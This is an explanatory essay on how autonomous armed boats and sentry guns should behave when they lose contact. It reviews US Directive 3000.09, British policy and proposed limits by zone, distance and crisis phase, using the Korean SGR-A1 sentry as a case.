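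A sensible compromise for a patrol boat that loses contact would be to keep shooting down incoming missiles but hold fire against other boats. In peacetime, holding fire carries little risk because most lost links are harmless. If a fleet's links fail 200 times a year because of weather or faulty equipment, and once a decade because of an attack, only about one failure in 2,000 comes from an attack. In a war, jamming may accompany every battle, and a boat that held fire against other boats whenever it lost contact would be of little use.

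### Directive 3000.09 and its successor

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no number of minutes or kilometres, so a weapon allowed to roam near a border for 30 minutes could comply if its commander intended that.

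The directive also aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. This definition clearly covers a boat firing on a trawler by mistake, but it fits a flash war less well, because two boats returning each other's fire could both be hitting targets their commanders had approved.

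Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges in operation, and must check after software changes that safety features still work. Before fielding the weapon, its developers must show they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. None of this can show how the weapon will react to a rival's secret software.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. But the directive exempts some defensive weapons, including supervised ones that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking equipment rather than people. An armed patrol boat that returned fire at a rival's boats might qualify, even though it could start a flash war. Its supervisor would have to be able to stop it before it did unacceptable damage, which may be impossible at 500 metres.

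The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA. The directive also doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. It does not require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the latest revision made the review process clearer without adding major new limits.

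The rules may have changed since then. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

Congress was considering firmer requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require ways for operators to intervene in an attack or end it, fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, and records of how a weapon chose its targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific, and neither had become law when Liang wrote.

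Written rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

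Britain's policy is stricter on paper. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But the policy allows people to control a weapon by setting its limits in advance, and the ministry accepts that, to stop a hypersonic missile, a ship may need to fire faster than a person could react. In practice, the British and American rules could permit many of the same weapons. Both let the people planning a weapon's use decide how much it may do on its own.

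### Limits by place and phase

Governments could make those decisions more predictable by fixing some of them before a crisis. They could require a person to approve each attack in peacetime and in a crisis, and allow machines more freedom only in war. But commanders will most want to lift the restriction during a crisis, when it matters most. As a safeguard, governments could let only political leaders lift it, with an order that expires after a day unless they renew it. A boat that lost contact would go back to its peacetime rules when the order expired.

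Restoring peacetime rules takes longer for weapons that are often out of contact. If a submersible checks for messages every 12 hours, its owner can't promise it will stop at once. But the two governments could agree to a ceasefire that begins 12 hours later, as long as every submersible receives its messages.

A rule that machines may fire only in defence needs a narrow definition of defence. Shooting at the boat that launched a missile may count as self-defence, but unlike shooting down the missile, it can start an exchange of fire. Automatic fire would therefore be much safer if governments limited it to incoming weapons. Explosive drone boats blur the distinction between boat and weapon because they are both. A navy could let its boats fire at a drone boat only after it ignored a warning and came within a set distance.

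Keeping boats apart gives people time to make that judgement. Two boats heading towards each other, each travelling at 20 metres a second, close the gap by 40 metres every second, so an officer who needs two minutes to understand a report needs them to start at least 4.8 kilometres apart. That distance gives almost no protection against a missile, so the rule works better if the boats on patrol carry only short-range weapons.

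A government could also ban its weapons from firing autonomously anywhere near a disputed reef or border. With such an autonomy-free zone, nobody has to judge whether a crisis has begun, but the zone depends on the same position data as any other geofence. A boat that can't determine its position should behave as if it were inside the zone.

### Sentries in the demilitarised zone

The SGR-A1 sentry on the Korean border is an easy case for most of these limits. Its mount is fixed, so it can't stray. Its operators can control it through a cable, which is much harder to jam than a radio link. The demilitarised zone is about four kilometres wide, and the line between the two Koreas runs roughly down the middle. A gun with an 800-metre range on the southern edge could not hit anyone within about a kilometre of that line.

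An incident in June 2024 shows why that distance matters. About 20 North Korean soldiers, many carrying tools, crossed the line into the southern half of the zone. They turned back after South Korean troops broadcast warnings and fired warning shots. South Korea's military thought they had probably crossed by accident. Since the SGR-A1 treats anyone in the zone as an enemy, one placed close to the line with an automatic mode switched on might have killed them, while one on the southern edge would have been out of range.

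Requiring human approval in peacetime would also have protected the soldiers, and it would have had few drawbacks for South Korea. Warning shots gave the soldiers time to leave, and the South had troops and artillery behind the border in case the crossing was an attack. If an invasion began, commanders could switch the sentries to automatic fire through the same cables, unless the opening bombardment had already cut them.

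A rule allowing only defensive fire would have helped less. An automated sentry that shoots someone walking towards it is defending territory, but by killing a person rather than stopping a missile. The American directive would require the full senior review for a similar weapon, because its exemptions for supervised defences cover only weapons that attack equipment.

A strait lacks most of the features that make the Korean case manageable. Fishing crews and merchant ships pass through, the boats rely on radio, and the two governments may not agree where the boundary lies.

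### Do limits invite an attack?

The military objection is that an enemy could jam a fleet, wait for its boats to hold fire and then sink them. A revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, makes a similar argument about speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes its warning that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

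The objection is strong if a large part of the fleet is exposed. Suppose a navy has 200 armed boats and keeps them all on patrol under strict limits. A rival that jams and sinks them has won the battle. If the navy keeps only 40 on patrol and spreads the other 160 among distant harbours, the same attack destroys a fifth of the fleet and alerts the rest. The navy can then keep strict limits on the patrol boats, because the country's defence doesn't depend on their firing first. Spreading the boats out is a weaker answer for a small country whose harbours are all within range of the rival's missiles.

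A boat allowed to fire freely under jamming would also be choosing targets by itself when it had the least evidence about what they were, a risk missing from the objection. A jammed boat can't compare what it sees with another ship's radar or ask headquarters whether a friendly vessel is nearby.

### What a rival could observe

A rival could use radar to check a distance rule, and photographs may show whether boats carry guns or long-range missiles. Approval rules and ammunition caps are much harder to check because they exist mainly in software.

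The rival could test how a boat responds to a lost link by jamming it, but this would be dangerous, and a boat that held fire once might not do so next time. If the owner announces that its boats hold fire when jammed, this may reassure the rival but also reveals how to disarm them. The owner could reduce this problem by publishing the distance its boats will keep, but not how they respond to jamming.

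Limits on when a boat may fire are useful even if a rival can't see them. A boat that needs approval before it shoots at another boat is less likely to start an exchange of fire by mistake. But secret limits do much less to reassure a rival that is deciding whether to strike first, because the rival has to plan for what the boats might do.
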